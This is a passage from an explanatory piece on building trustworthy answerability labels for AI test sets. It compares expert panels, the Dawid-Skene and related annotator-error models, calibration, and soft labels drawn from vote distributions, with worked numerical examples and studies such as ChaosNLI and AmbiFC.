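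The choice of labels also changed how much a model appeared to improve. Krause and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. An older model scored 0.952 against the specialists' majority and 0.942 against their consensus, while a newer one scored 0.986 against both. The improvement was therefore 0.034 with the majority labels and 0.044 with the consensus labels.

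In a study of chest X-rays, discussion helped with some disputes more than others. For *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) gave 1,100 X-rays to two separate panels of three radiologists. They measured agreement between the panels with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

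| Finding | Single radiologists | Panel majorities | Panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fracture** | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| **Fluid in the lungs** | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| **Enlarged heart** | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| **Airspace opacity** | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| **Collapsed lung** | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| **Nodule** | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Discussion helped with fractures because most disputes were about something one radiologist had seen and the others had overlooked. But Duggan and colleagues did equally well with much less effort by counting a fracture as present if any one of the three radiologists had reported it, which gave an alpha of 0.75. This suggests that a low vote threshold may work as well as an expert panel for answerability labels when the problem is that answers are hard to find.

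For nodules, discussion slightly reduced agreement between the two panels, because one hedged more often than the other. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, the panels reached opposite verdicts after discussing the same image. Either verdict would look authoritative to someone who had not seen the other.

Unlike these studies, *Validation of consensus panel diagnosis in dementia*, led by Matthew Gabel and Norman Foster, could check its panels against the truth, because autopsies had confirmed the diagnoses of its 45 patients. According to Alzforum's *Dementia Diagnosis*, panels that discussed the patients' clinical records were right 84% of the time, compared with about 70% for individual trainees and nearly 80% for individual experts. With brain scans, individuals and panels were both right about 90% of the time, so discussion did not improve accuracy. Gabel's explanation is that the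 panellists had all received the same training in reading scans, so they tended to make the same mistakes. A panel for a test about leases might therefore do better with a lawyer and a housing adviser than with two lawyers from the same firm.

### When the experts disagree

The strongest objection to expert adjudication is that experts often disagree too. The legal experts recruited by Ravichander and colleagues disagreed on 26 of 100 privacy questions, even by a lenient measure. Two experts were counted as disagreeing only if the passages they selected did not overlap, and a question counted as disputed only if more than one expert departed from the majority.

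On the question about other uses of a customer's DNA, the experts disagreed over whether to accept the company's boilerplate promise to follow its policy. A model might reply, "No, it uses your DNA only as described." That answer is warranted if the tie-breaker accepts the promise, and premature if she does not. Ravichander and colleagues regard such differences as valid, legally informed opinions. If they are right, the tie-breaker is choosing between two reasonable positions rather than correcting a mistake.

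A defender of adjudication can reply that a panel could have resolved many of the 26 disputes. It could have reworded or split the eleven questions that the experts read differently. It could also have added a "partially answerable" label, like the one in RaCGEval. When a user asked who was allowed to use an app, most experts declined to answer, but others pointed to a clause barring children under 13, and this label could accommodate both views. Disputes about how to interpret the policy, or ones that stem from personal views about what counts as enough, would be harder to settle this way.

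The privacy dataset also shows how experts' dissent can be lost. If a minority of experts declined to answer a question, Ravichander and colleagues removed those responses, reasoning that declining is often legally sound but seldom useful to the person asking. A test of answerability, however, should keep such dissent, even when only one lawyer judges that the policy doesn't answer the question.

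### Dominant panellists

One senior or forceful member can also decide a panel's outcome. If three experts are each independently right 85% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. If two of them always defer to the third, the panel is right only 85% of the time, though the builder still pays for three experts and the labels look unanimous. In the dementia study by Handels and colleagues, none of the three specialists felt unable to speak, but one thought that they did not participate equally in the discussion.

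The usual remedy is to collect independent judgements first and then have panellists exchange written reasons anonymously. The radiologists in the study by Duggan and colleagues did this, commenting in random order, and resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds. In one case, most of the panel thought a patient's heart was a normal size until the dissenter compared its width with that of the chest and convinced the others. Similarly, even a junior annotator can persuade a panel by quoting the relevant clause of a lease.

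Anonymous panellists can still feel pressure to conform, because they can see when they are outnumbered. Written reasons can also sway people who aren't equipped to judge them. In an experiment for *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed their disagreements with a language model about whether parts of an answer were relevant. They adopted the model's verdict more often when the topic was only close to their field than when they knew the specific subject. A builder whose test mixes leases with radiology reports should therefore send each dispute to someone who knows its subject.

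## The case for estimating each annotator's error rates

Experts are expensive, and a builder who sends them only contested items learns nothing about the rest. But the votes also provide evidence about which annotators tend to be wrong, and in which direction. An annotator who repeatedly reports "no answer" where her colleagues find one is probably skimming, so her next "no answer" should count for less. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method based on this reasoning that estimates every annotator's error rates and every item's true label together, without an answer key. The Dawid-Skene model is the best-known latent-class model, and it suits answerability well because annotators' mistakes on this task are mostly in one direction.

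### Missed answers outnumber invented ones

An annotator can miss an answer if she stops reading too soon, but to invent one she has to select a passage that doesn't answer the question. In *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) asked trained linguists to check 200 Finnish and Russian items from their multilingual dataset. The annotators' selected passages were correct 92% of the time, but their reports of no answer were correct only 85% of the time. All the errors about whether an answer existed were failures to find one. These failures occurred in articles of under 1,000 words as well as in long ones, so length was not the only cause.

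Between half and two-thirds of the items in those two languages have an answer, so the annotators missed roughly one answer in ten. Clark and colleagues expected that three judgements per question would largely solve the problem. They are right at that miss rate, because a majority of three independent annotators would miss only 2.8% of answers. But single annotators in Natural Questions had a recall of 67.6%, although some of the shortfall came from choosing a different passage. If independent annotators each miss 30% of answers, a majority of three will miss about 22%.

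### The model

The Dawid-Skene model needs the proportion of items that are answerable, written π, and an error-rate table for each annotator. With two labels, each table has four entries but only two free numbers, because each row adds up to 100%. Here is the table for an annotator who finds 70% of real answers and reports an answer 5% of the time when there is none.

| | Reports "answerable" | Reports "unanswerable" |
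|---|---|---|
| **Truly answerable** | 70% | 30% |
| **Truly unanswerable** | 5% | 95% |

The probability that an item is answerable, given its votes, is called the posterior. Bayes' rule gives it as

P(answerable | votes) = πA / (πA + (1 − π)U).

Here A is the probability of the observed votes if the item is answerable, which is the product of one entry from the top row of each annotator's table. U is the same product from the bottom rows. Multiplying is correct only if annotators err independently given the true label.

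If a builder knew each annotator's true error rates, no rule would label more items correctly than the Dawid-Skene formula with those rates. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses the same formula for this ideal rule and for Dawid-Skene. The only difference is that the ideal rule takes its error rates from items with known labels, while Dawid-Skene estimates them from the votes.

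### One vote against two

Three annotators look for a clause on pets in the tenant's forty-page lease. One finds a passage that she thinks settles the question, and the other two mark the question unanswerable. All three have the error rates in the table above, and half of the test items are answerable.

If the lease does answer the question, the probability of these votes is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045. The posterior probability that the item is answerable is 0.063 / (0.063 + 0.045) = 0.58, so it is probably answerable even though two of the three annotators labelled it unanswerable.

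The single "answerable" vote outweighs the two "unanswerable" votes because annotators often miss answers but rarely invent them. An "answerable" vote is 14 times as likely on an answerable item as on an unanswerable one (0.7/0.05). An "unanswerable" vote is only about three times as likely on an unanswerable item as on an answerable one (0.95/0.3), so two of them together favour "unanswerable" by a factor of about ten.

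However, this label depends on what share of the test's items are answerable. If only 40% are, the posterior falls to 0.48 and the label changes back to "unanswerable".

| "Answerable" votes out of three | Posterior if half of items are answerable | Posterior if 40% are answerable |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **One** | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| **Two** | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| **Three** | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

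A language model that replies "The lease doesn't say" has therefore abstained needlessly in the first test and correctly in the second, although the lease, the reply and the votes are identical. The label changes at π ≈ 0.42, and real datasets fall on both sides of that value. In TyDi QA, the article contains an answer for 76% of Arabic questions and 24% of Kiswahili ones. With the error rates above, one vote against two would give a posterior of 0.82 in Arabic and 0.31 in Kiswahili.

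A lone report of an answer is more likely to be mistaken where answers are rare, so it is reasonable that adding unanswerable leases to a test can change the label of a lease already in it, though a critic may find this strange. A majority vote ignores how common answers are, so it doesn't always get the most labels right. When half of the items are answerable, labelling an item answerable on just one vote in three gets 91.5% of labels right, compared with 88.8% for a majority vote. When 40% are answerable, the majority vote is slightly better, at 90.9% to 90.4%.

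If all annotators have the same error rates, as here, the model only chooses a vote threshold, which a builder could set by hand. It can do more when annotators differ. For example, one of the three might be careful and find 95% of answers, while the other two skim and find half. All three still invent answers 5% of the time, and half of the items are answerable. If only the careful annotator reports an answer, the posterior probability that the item is answerable is 0.84. If only one of the skimmers does, it is 0.22, because the careful annotator would almost certainly have seen a real answer. Any vote threshold would give these two items the same label, because each has one vote.

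The builder must therefore know who cast each vote, and can't fit the model to a dataset that publishes only totals, such as "three of five".

### Estimating the rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm to estimate the true labels and each annotator's error rates when neither is known. They start with a rough guess at the labels and estimate the error rates by counting each annotator's errors against it. They then put those rates into the formula to work out the probable labels, and repeat the two steps with the updated labels.

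The usual first guess at each item's probability of being answerable is its vote share. In the maximisation step, the builder treats the current probabilities as fractions of items and counts each annotator's errors. Suppose an annotator has judged four items with current probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. These add up to two answerable items and two unanswerable ones. She reported an answer only on the first, so she found 0.9 answerable items out of 2, a detection rate of 45%. She also wrongly reported an answer on 0.1 unanswerable items out of 2, a rate of 5%. If these were the only items, the new estimate of π would be 2/4 = 0.5.

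In the expectation step, the builder puts the new rates into the posterior formula to get a new probability for every item. She then recounts the errors using those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. No round makes the observed votes less probable under the model.

The starting point matters because the votes are exactly as probable under the sensible solution as they are if every label is reversed and every annotator is usually wrong. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, describe the same symmetry in some related models and start from the majority vote, which leads the algorithm to the sensible solution. The method can therefore correct the majority on particular items only if the majority is usually right.

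### Hard items and careless annotators

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that an annotator is as likely to miss an answer in the first line of a notice as in a schedule about parking. GLAD, published by Jacob Whitehill and colleagues in 2009, lets items differ in difficulty. It gives each annotator an ability θ and each item an easiness e^γ, and the probability of a correct judgement is σ(θe^γ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with easiness 1 and 62% on one with easiness 0.25, and her accuracy approaches 50% as items get harder.

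GLAD has two drawbacks for answerability labels. Under GLAD, an annotator is equally likely to be right whichever label is true, so the model can't represent someone who often misses answers but rarely invents them. A competent annotator in the model also never does worse than a coin toss on any question, but most people without medical training will misjudge whether "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" rules out pneumonia.

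Wullschleger and colleagues test alternatives from item response theory, a statistical framework used for exams. In these models, the probability of a correct judgement depends on the annotator's ability minus the item's difficulty, so an annotator can be wrong more often than right on a hard item. One version also lets ability depend on the true label, which allows for annotators who make mistakes mostly in one direction. On six datasets with expert labels, these models recovered the true labels more consistently than most established methods, though they were not the best on every dataset.

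MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues published in 2013, is a model in which an annotator either gives the correct label for an item or stops paying attention and answers from habit. With two labels, this is another way to write a Dawid-Skene table. Someone who pays attention 65% of the time, and otherwise clicks "answerable" one time in seven, will mark 70% of answerable questions and 5% of unanswerable ones as answerable, as in the table above. MACE adds a plausible explanation of the errors and a single trust score for each annotator, which helps a builder decide whom to retrain or drop.

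### When the model beats a vote

Estimating each annotator's error rates helps most when annotators differ widely in accuracy. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated 12 annotators labelling 1,500 items, half of them positive. Five annotators were right 85% to 97% of the time, five were right 58% to 72% of the time, and two were right at most half of the time. In a second version, every annotator was 10 percentage points worse at recognising positive items and 10 points better at recognising negative ones. The second version is closer to answerability labelling if "positive" means that the text contains an answer.

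| Votes per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Majority vote, positives often missed | Dawid-Skene, positives often missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three** | 81.2% | 88.2% | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| **Five** | 87.3% | 94.4% | 84.1% | 95.0% |
| **Seven** | 91.0% | 97.0% | 86.8% | 97.5% |

The model's advantage was six to seven points in the first version and 8.7 to 10.8 in the second. In both versions, the model did better with five votes per item than majority vote did with seven, so it could also save a builder money.

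These results are close to a best case. Beskorovainyi generated the votes as the model assumes, with independent errors and no hard items. Each simulated annotator also judged between 375 and 875 items on average, which is plenty for estimating error rates. Much of the gain in the first version came from the two worst annotators. When Beskorovainyi replaced them with mediocre ones, the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points. A builder who screens annotators with a quiz should expect an advantage closer to that, plus whatever she gains from one-sided errors.

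The study also tested a simpler way to weight annotators, which slightly raises the weight of an annotator's vote when she agrees with the consensus and slightly lowers it when she doesn't. This was no better than majority vote with three votes per item and about two points better with seven. The weights were capped, and most annotators, both good and mediocre, reached the cap.

With real annotators, the advantage is smaller and sometimes disappears. On the datasets that Purificato and colleagues tested, the best weighted method beat majority vote by three points when each item had five votes, but did not beat it with twenty. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* argues that majority vote does better than Dawid-Skene or GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators, because the complex models fit noise. Its evidence is mixed, since one of the three studies it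 cites, by Silviu Paun and colleagues (2018), found that models such as Dawid-Skene did better than voting. Still, a large panel of good annotators leaves few errors to correct, so small mistakes in the estimated error rates could cancel the benefit.

The number of items matters as well. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, had panels of five language models rate summaries, chatbot replies and translations, and compared the combined ratings with human ones. Dawid-Skene did worse than a plain average on all three tasks with only 50 items, but better on all three with the full sets of 360 to 19,725 items. For summaries, its correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.514 with 50 items to 0.561 with 1,600, while the average's rose from 0.518 to 0.543. Most of these ratings were on three- or five-point scales, which require larger error-rate tables than yes/no labels, so the model should need fewer items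 for answerability.

### Too few votes to learn from

An annotator who has judged only 20 items, half of them answerable, provides very little evidence about her reliability. Even with a perfect answer key, an estimate of her 70% detection rate would typically be off by about 14 percentage points. If she invents answers 5% of the time, she has a 60% chance of inventing none on the ten unanswerable items. Her estimated rate will then be zero, and her vote for "answerable" will settle any item, however many colleagues disagree.

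Natural Questions is much better suited to estimating each annotator's error rates, because each made over 1,500 judgements if they shared the development and test questions equally. A dataset builder who hires hundreds of crowdworkers for a few minutes each should probably estimate one table of error rates for the whole crowd, or count votes.

Smoothing reduces the problem of zeros by adding a small number of imaginary judgements, most of them correct, to each annotator's record. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses a weight of 2 for correct labels and 0.5 for each incorrect one. Adding these weights to the counts would give an annotator with no invented answers in ten items an estimated rate of 0.5/12.5 = 4%.

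Two annotators' error rates can't be determined from their labels alone, no matter how many items they judge. If both have the error rates from the lease example and half of the items are answerable, they will both say "answerable" on 24.6% of items, both say "unanswerable" on 49.6%, and disagree on 25.8%. Other error rates would produce exactly the same percentages.

| | Items that are answerable | Answers missed | Answers invented | Posterior after a split vote |
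|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True rates** | 50% | 30% | 5% | 0.82 |
| **Annotators never invent answers** | 57% | 34% | 0% | 1 |
| **Annotators never miss answers** | 21% | 0% | 21% | 0 |

All three rows fit the votes equally well, but every contested item is answerable in the middle row and unanswerable in the bottom one. This happens because two annotators can vote in four combinations, whose frequencies provide three independent numbers, while the model has five unknowns (π and two rates for each annotator). Three annotators can vote in eight combinations, which provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Ahn also needs at least three judges to determine their reliabilities in a related model.

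Even a third annotator may not be enough on a small test. Exactly one of the three would say "answerable" on 16% of items under the true rates, compared with 13% if annotators never invented answers and 31% if they never missed any. With 200 items, chance typically shifts that share by two or three percentage points, so the votes would let us rule out that annotators never miss an answer, but could easily be consistent with annotators never inventing one.

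Expert labels can supply the missing information. In the GitHub study, two language models classified code comments that mention AI, and the researchers used 400 comments with human labels to set the starting values for π and the error rates. With only two annotators, many sets of rates fit the votes, and the EM algorithm stops once it reaches any of them, so the starting values strongly affect the estimates.

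Expert labels are especially informative on contested items. In the two-annotator example, an expert who checked 20 split votes would find about 16 of them answerable. That would show that the annotators sometimes miss answers, and the builder could apply this finding to hundreds of splits that the expert never saw. Under ordinary adjudication, the same 20 decisions would settle only 20 labels. The expert should also check some unanimous items, because split votes don't show how often both annotators miss the same answer.

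### How far to trust the probabilities

A posterior of 0.98 is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 98% of the items that receive it are answerable. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 39 datasets with human annotators and known labels. They grouped items by each method's confidence in its chosen label and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 12.0 percentage points for vote shares, 13.6 for Dawid-Skene and 13.7 for GLAD.

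The errors were in opposite directions. Vote shares understated the probability that the majority label was correct. If a thousand annotators are each independently right 80% of the time, about 800 will vote for the correct label, giving it a vote share of about 0.8 even though it is practically certain. Singer and colleagues prove that, as a panel grows, vote shares become calibrated only if the annotators' average accuracy approaches 100%.

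Dawid-Skene and GLAD produced overconfident label probabilities. Singer and colleagues also prove that the posterior formula is perfectly calibrated when its assumptions hold and its error rates are correct, so the overconfidence must come from bad estimates or false assumptions. Shared mistakes are a likely cause, because the formula treats each vote as independent evidence even when two annotators were misled in the same way.

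Much of this overconfidence can be corrected using a small set of items with known labels. The standard method, temperature scaling, raises every probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1, with T chosen to fit the known labels. With T = 2, a posterior of 0.98 becomes 0.88. The correction reduced the average gap from 13.6 to 5.9 points for Dawid-Skene, but only from 12.0 to 10.6 for vote shares. It never moves a probability across 0.5, so every item keeps its label, but it can change which items get a second look. If an expert reviews everything between 0.1 and 0.9, an item at 0.98 would be skipped without the correction and reviewed with it.

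Results on individual tasks can differ from these averages. One of the 39 datasets asks whether one short text follows from another, which is close to a sufficiency judgement. On its 800 pairs of texts, with ten votes each, the gap was 6.8 points for uncorrected Dawid-Skene and 16.9 for vote shares.

The Dawid-Skene model has a deeper problem if answerability is a matter of degree, because it sorts items into a fixed number of classes and treats all other variation as error. Ahn proves that if the underlying quality is continuous, the model's accuracy, measured as the squared correlation between estimated and true quality, can level off below the best achievable value, however many items it is fitted to. On five-point scales, this permanent shortfall was only 0.0023 with five equally reliable judges but rose to 0.050 with forty. More judges make finer distinctions possible, and a model with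 five classes can't represent them.

Ahn also proves that Dawid-Skene usually needs more items than a model that knows the rating scale is ordered, even when quality does come in classes. In one set of calculations, it needed about 12 times as many on a five-point scale and three to four times as many on a three-point scale. It needs no extra items when there are only two classes, so this drawback doesn't apply to a yes/no answerability label. The permanent shortfall might apply, although Ahn calculated its size only for five-point scales.

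In practice, a careful annotator can get a high estimated error rate because she applies a different standard of proof. A strict reader says that Priya's umbrella doesn't establish that it was raining, and she judges many similar items the same way. If most of her colleagues accept likely inferences, the EM algorithm will estimate that she often marks answerable questions as unanswerable. Her "unanswerable" votes will then count for less on every item in the test, including the leases where only she noticed that a page was missing.

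## The case for keeping the whole distribution of judgements

The Dawid-Skene model discounts the strict reader's votes because it treats every departure from the true label as an error. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that many such departures are not errors. She uses "human label variation" for plausible differences in how people label the same item, and keeps "error" for mistakes such as lapses of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the labellers cannot all be right, when sometimes they can.

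Plank accepts that a single correct label makes sense for a question such as whether a picture contains a bird, but it makes less sense when someone asks a friend if everything is OK and the friend replies, "I'm just mad at my agent." One annotator may take that as a yes, since nothing serious has happened, and another as a no. If both readings are reasonable, a dataset that records only one misrepresents how people understand the reply. Plank therefore wants dataset builders to release every annotator's label and researchers to compare models with the spread of human judgements as well as with a single label.

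For the blender question, a soft label of 0.6 preserves both readings of the policy, whereas the majority label keeps only one.

### Disagreement that more votes do not remove

If carelessness alone caused disagreement, a larger panel should settle on one answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), asked 50 crowdworkers to judge how likely one sentence was to be true given another, using a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and unusable items, they had 496 sentence pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

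For each pair, they held back ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which should fit well if ratings scatter around one true value. The other could have several peaks. On nearly every pair, the second model predicted the held-back ratings at least as well as the first, and on 20% of pairs it had a second peak with more than a fifth of the weight. In one of those pairs, raters disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it with force.

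The other 80% of pairs had no sizeable second group, and a single label describes most of them well. The case for soft labels therefore rests on a minority of items, but a builder can't identify those items without collecting many votes.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also checked whether people were disagreeing because they had too little context. They showed raters a new set of items as single words, as sentences or with a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Given only the words, people agreed that boating might or might not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group still thought it left the question open. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase, but the experiment provides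 no evidence that extra context reduces disagreement.

The largest study of this kind is *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), which built the ChaosNLI dataset by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Of these, 3,113 came from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and were items on which the original five annotators had split three to two. For these items, annotators decided whether a text implied a statement, contradicted it or did neither, and "neither" is close to a judgement that the text is insufficient.

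The majority label from 100 new annotators differed from that of the original five on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Some splits nearly disappeared with more annotators, as when three of the original five thought that a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones thought this could not be determined from the text. Other splits remained even with 100 annotators. When a caption described a person gliding with a huge parachute, 50 of them accepted that the person was "falling to safety".

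Nie and colleagues then had a separate group of 100 people label 200 items from each source. The two groups' majority labels differed on 6% of the SNLI items and 14% of the MNLI items, but their label distributions were very similar. The average Jensen-Shannon distance between the distributions, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1, was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. Two random samples of 100 from the same population would typically differ by about 0.06. So the spread of opinion on contested items was reproducible even when the majority label was not, which is probably the best evidence for soft labels.

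The smallest distances among the nine models that Nie and colleagues tested were 0.22 and 0.31. On MNLI, a model that gave each label a probability of one third would have done slightly better than any of them. Researchers still use ChaosNLI to compare newer language models with human opinion, as in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) and *SHALA-LLM* (2026).

### Splits over "not enough information"

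The fact-checking dataset AmbiFC is closer to answerability. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version. Crowdworkers rewrote yes/no search queries as claims, such as "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." Annotators then judged whether each section of a Wikipedia page supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral, meaning it lacked enough information for a verdict. Two annotators read every section, and three more read it if either found evidence.

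| Annotators divided between | Number of disagreements |
|---|---|
| **Supported and neutral** | 20,366 |
| **Refuted and neutral** | 10,778 |
| **Supported and refuted** | 6,248 |

Most of these disagreements (83%) were about answerability, because one side thought the section was enough to settle the claim and the other thought it was not. People seldom drew opposite conclusions from the same text.

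In the 2021 version, Thorne and colleagues used MACE to reduce the votes to single labels and dropped the 5% of annotations with the highest model uncertainty. The later AmbiFC release keeps the individual judgements, so a section that three readers found sufficient and two found neutral can have that split as its label.

### Making a soft label

The simplest soft label is the vote share. *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022) compares it with a softmax of the vote counts and with the posteriors from Dawid-Skene and MACE. The softmax gives "answerable" a probability of eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵘ), where *a* and *u* are the numbers of votes for "answerable" and "unanswerable". The table shows the results of three of these methods for panels of different sizes, all with a 60% majority. The posterior is calculated using the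 error rates from the lease example and assuming that half of the items are answerable.

| | 3 of 5 votes | 6 of 10 votes | 60 of 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vote share** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Softmax of counts** | 0.73 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |
| **Dawid-Skene posterior** | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

A softmax over the vote counts never gives an option zero probability, which is convenient in training. But the probabilities depend on the size of the lead in votes, so doubling the panel changes the label even if opinion is divided in the same proportions.

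The vote share estimates the proportion of readers who would accept the policy as sufficient for the blender question, whereas the posterior is calculated on the assumption that the question has one true label. A builder should use the vote share if they think the two dissenters read the policy reasonably, and the posterior if they think the dissenters overlooked something. The posterior can also serve as partial credit when scoring a model.

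Wright and Augenstein used each method to train a model and tested the result on data from a different source. No method was best on all four tasks. The softmax worked well for judging whether one text follows from another and poorly for detecting toxic comments, while the annotator models did the reverse. Combining the methods gave the most consistent results. Training on soft labels seems to help in general. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), it matched or beat the accuracy of training on single labels across three datasets and reduced the models' divergence from the annotators by 32% on average.

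These results are less helpful to someone building a test. A researcher can choose training labels by seeing which ones produce the best model, but needs trusted test labels to decide which model is best.

### Scoring a model against a soft label

Suppose a model gives the blender question a probability q of being answerable, and the vote share is p = 0.6. There are three common ways to score q.

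Expected agreement is the probability that the model's decision matches that of a randomly chosen annotator. If a share p of annotators judged the question answerable, and the model answers with probability q and otherwise abstains, expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When p is 0.6, a model that always answers scores 0.6 and one that always abstains scores 0.4, so an abstention counts as 40% correct and 60% needless.

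Cross-entropy, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), penalises confident mistakes heavily. The Brier score, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², is the average squared difference between q and the individual votes, with "answerable" counted as 1 and "unanswerable" as 0. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Model's probability of "answerable" | Expected agreement | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
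| **0.1** | 0.42 | 1.42 | 0.49 |
| **0.5** | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| **0.6** | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| **0.9** | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| **1** | 0.60 | infinite | 0.40 |

Cross-entropy and the Brier score are best when the model's probability equals the vote share. Expected agreement is best when the model always sides with the majority, so it gives developers no reason to build a model that recognises contested items. Contested items do affect expected agreement less, because a model gains only 0.2 by siding with the majority on the blender item, compared with 1 point on a unanimous item.

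Even a perfect model can't get below 0.67 or 0.24 on this item, because the annotators disagree. Researchers often subtract the minimum so that a perfect score is zero. For cross-entropy, the remainder is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

A chatbot normally replies in text, so a tester who wants a probability has to ask for it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for the probability of each label in tasks such as recognising hate speech, and the probabilities consistently added up to one. Telling the models to consider several viewpoints improved their predictions of the majority label, but they still reproduced the spread of opinion poorly.

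### How little five votes reveal

A vote share from a small panel is a rough estimate. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.22 for five votes and 0.05 for 100 when p is near one half. If 60% of all readers would call the blender item answerable, a panel of five has a 35% chance of splitting three to two in favour. If only 40% would, the chance is still 23%, so a three-to-two split is weak evidence about which side most readers would take.

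*Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (Klugmann and Kondermann, 2025) recommends reporting uncertainty about the vote share with a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior distribution over the possible shares and updates it with the votes. If every share is equally plausible beforehand, three votes out of five give a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.88. Sixty out of 100 narrow it to roughly 0.50 to 0.69.

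Large panels take a lot of annotator time. The typical ChaosNLI worker spent only 10 to 13 seconds on each item. Natural Questions annotators took 80 seconds, and at that rate 100 judgements would require more than two hours of work per question.

*Embracing Ambiguity* (2021) argues that even five labels per item are better than a single verdict. The arithmetic supports this for an average over a whole test, because expected agreement, cross-entropy and the Brier score all change in proportion to the vote share, so overestimates on some items offset underestimates on others. On 1,000 items with five independent votes each, sampling error typically shifts a model's average expected agreement by less than one percentage point. Majority vote often gives closely divided items the label that only a minority of annotators would choose, and adding more items doesn't make this less common.

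The errors do not cancel if the test measures the distance between the model's probability and each item's vote share. A model that correctly gave 0.6 would still have an average squared error of 0.048 against shares from five votes. Small panels are therefore enough to compare models' average scores, but not to decide which items are ambiguous.

### What an average leaves out

Decker, Amblard and Breitholtz (2026), in *Do we need to answer that question?*, averaged two annotators' scores for each question instead of settling on one label. They had a language model generate 7,124 questions from transcripts of British conversations, and the annotators judged whether the rest of each conversation answered them. Annotators scored each question 0 for no answer, 1 for a partial answer or an admission that nobody knew, and 2 for a full answer. They agreed on 80% of questions, with a kappa of 0.53.

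A mean of 1 can result from both annotators finding a partial answer, or from one finding a full answer and the other finding none. Decker and colleagues also published the separate scores, so other researchers can tell these cases apart.

A vote share can also hide a disagreement about the answer itself. If three annotators say the customer can return the blender and two say she can't, all five have judged the question answerable and the vote share is 1. Klugmann and Kondermann's ambiguity measure captures both problems by treating "can't solve" separately from the other responses. It is the probability that one annotator finds the question unsolvable, or else gives a different answer from a second annotator who finds it solvable:

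ambiguity = 1 − (Σ qₖ²) / (1 − q₀),

where q₀ is the share of "can't solve" responses and each qₖ is the share giving a particular answer. If everyone responds "can't solve", the measure is set at 1.

The blender question has an ambiguity of 1 − 0.36/0.6 = 0.4 with three votes for "yes" and two for "can't solve", and 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48 with three for "yes" and two for "no". But five votes for "can't solve" give the maximum of 1, even though the annotators all agree that the question is unanswerable. A builder could use the measure to find items that are hard to answer, but would also need the share of "can't solve" responses to know which ones are contested.

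### When a vote share records mistakes

Critics of soft labels object that a vote share mixes careless errors with real ambiguity. Plank acknowledges that separating the two is an unsolved problem.

Nie and colleagues screened their workers to prevent mistakes. On the two inference datasets, 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five easy items, and the researchers blocked another 14% for poor results on further items with known answers. The remaining workers were right on about 92% of such items. Even with this strict screening, a perfectly clear item would therefore get a vote share of about 0.92.

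Pavlick and Kwiatkowski assumed that mistakes would scatter ratings around one value, whereas real differences of interpretation would produce separate groups. This is reasonable for their sentences of at most 20 words, but not for a forty-page lease. Annotators who find the clause on pets and those who miss it will form two groups, even if everyone would agree after reading it. If 40% find the clause, the vote share of 0.4 measures how hard it is to find. Thorne and colleagues' data suggest the same problem, because agreement was higher for article introductions (a kappa of 0.52) than overall (0.36). They attribute the difference partly to information being thinly spread in later sections.

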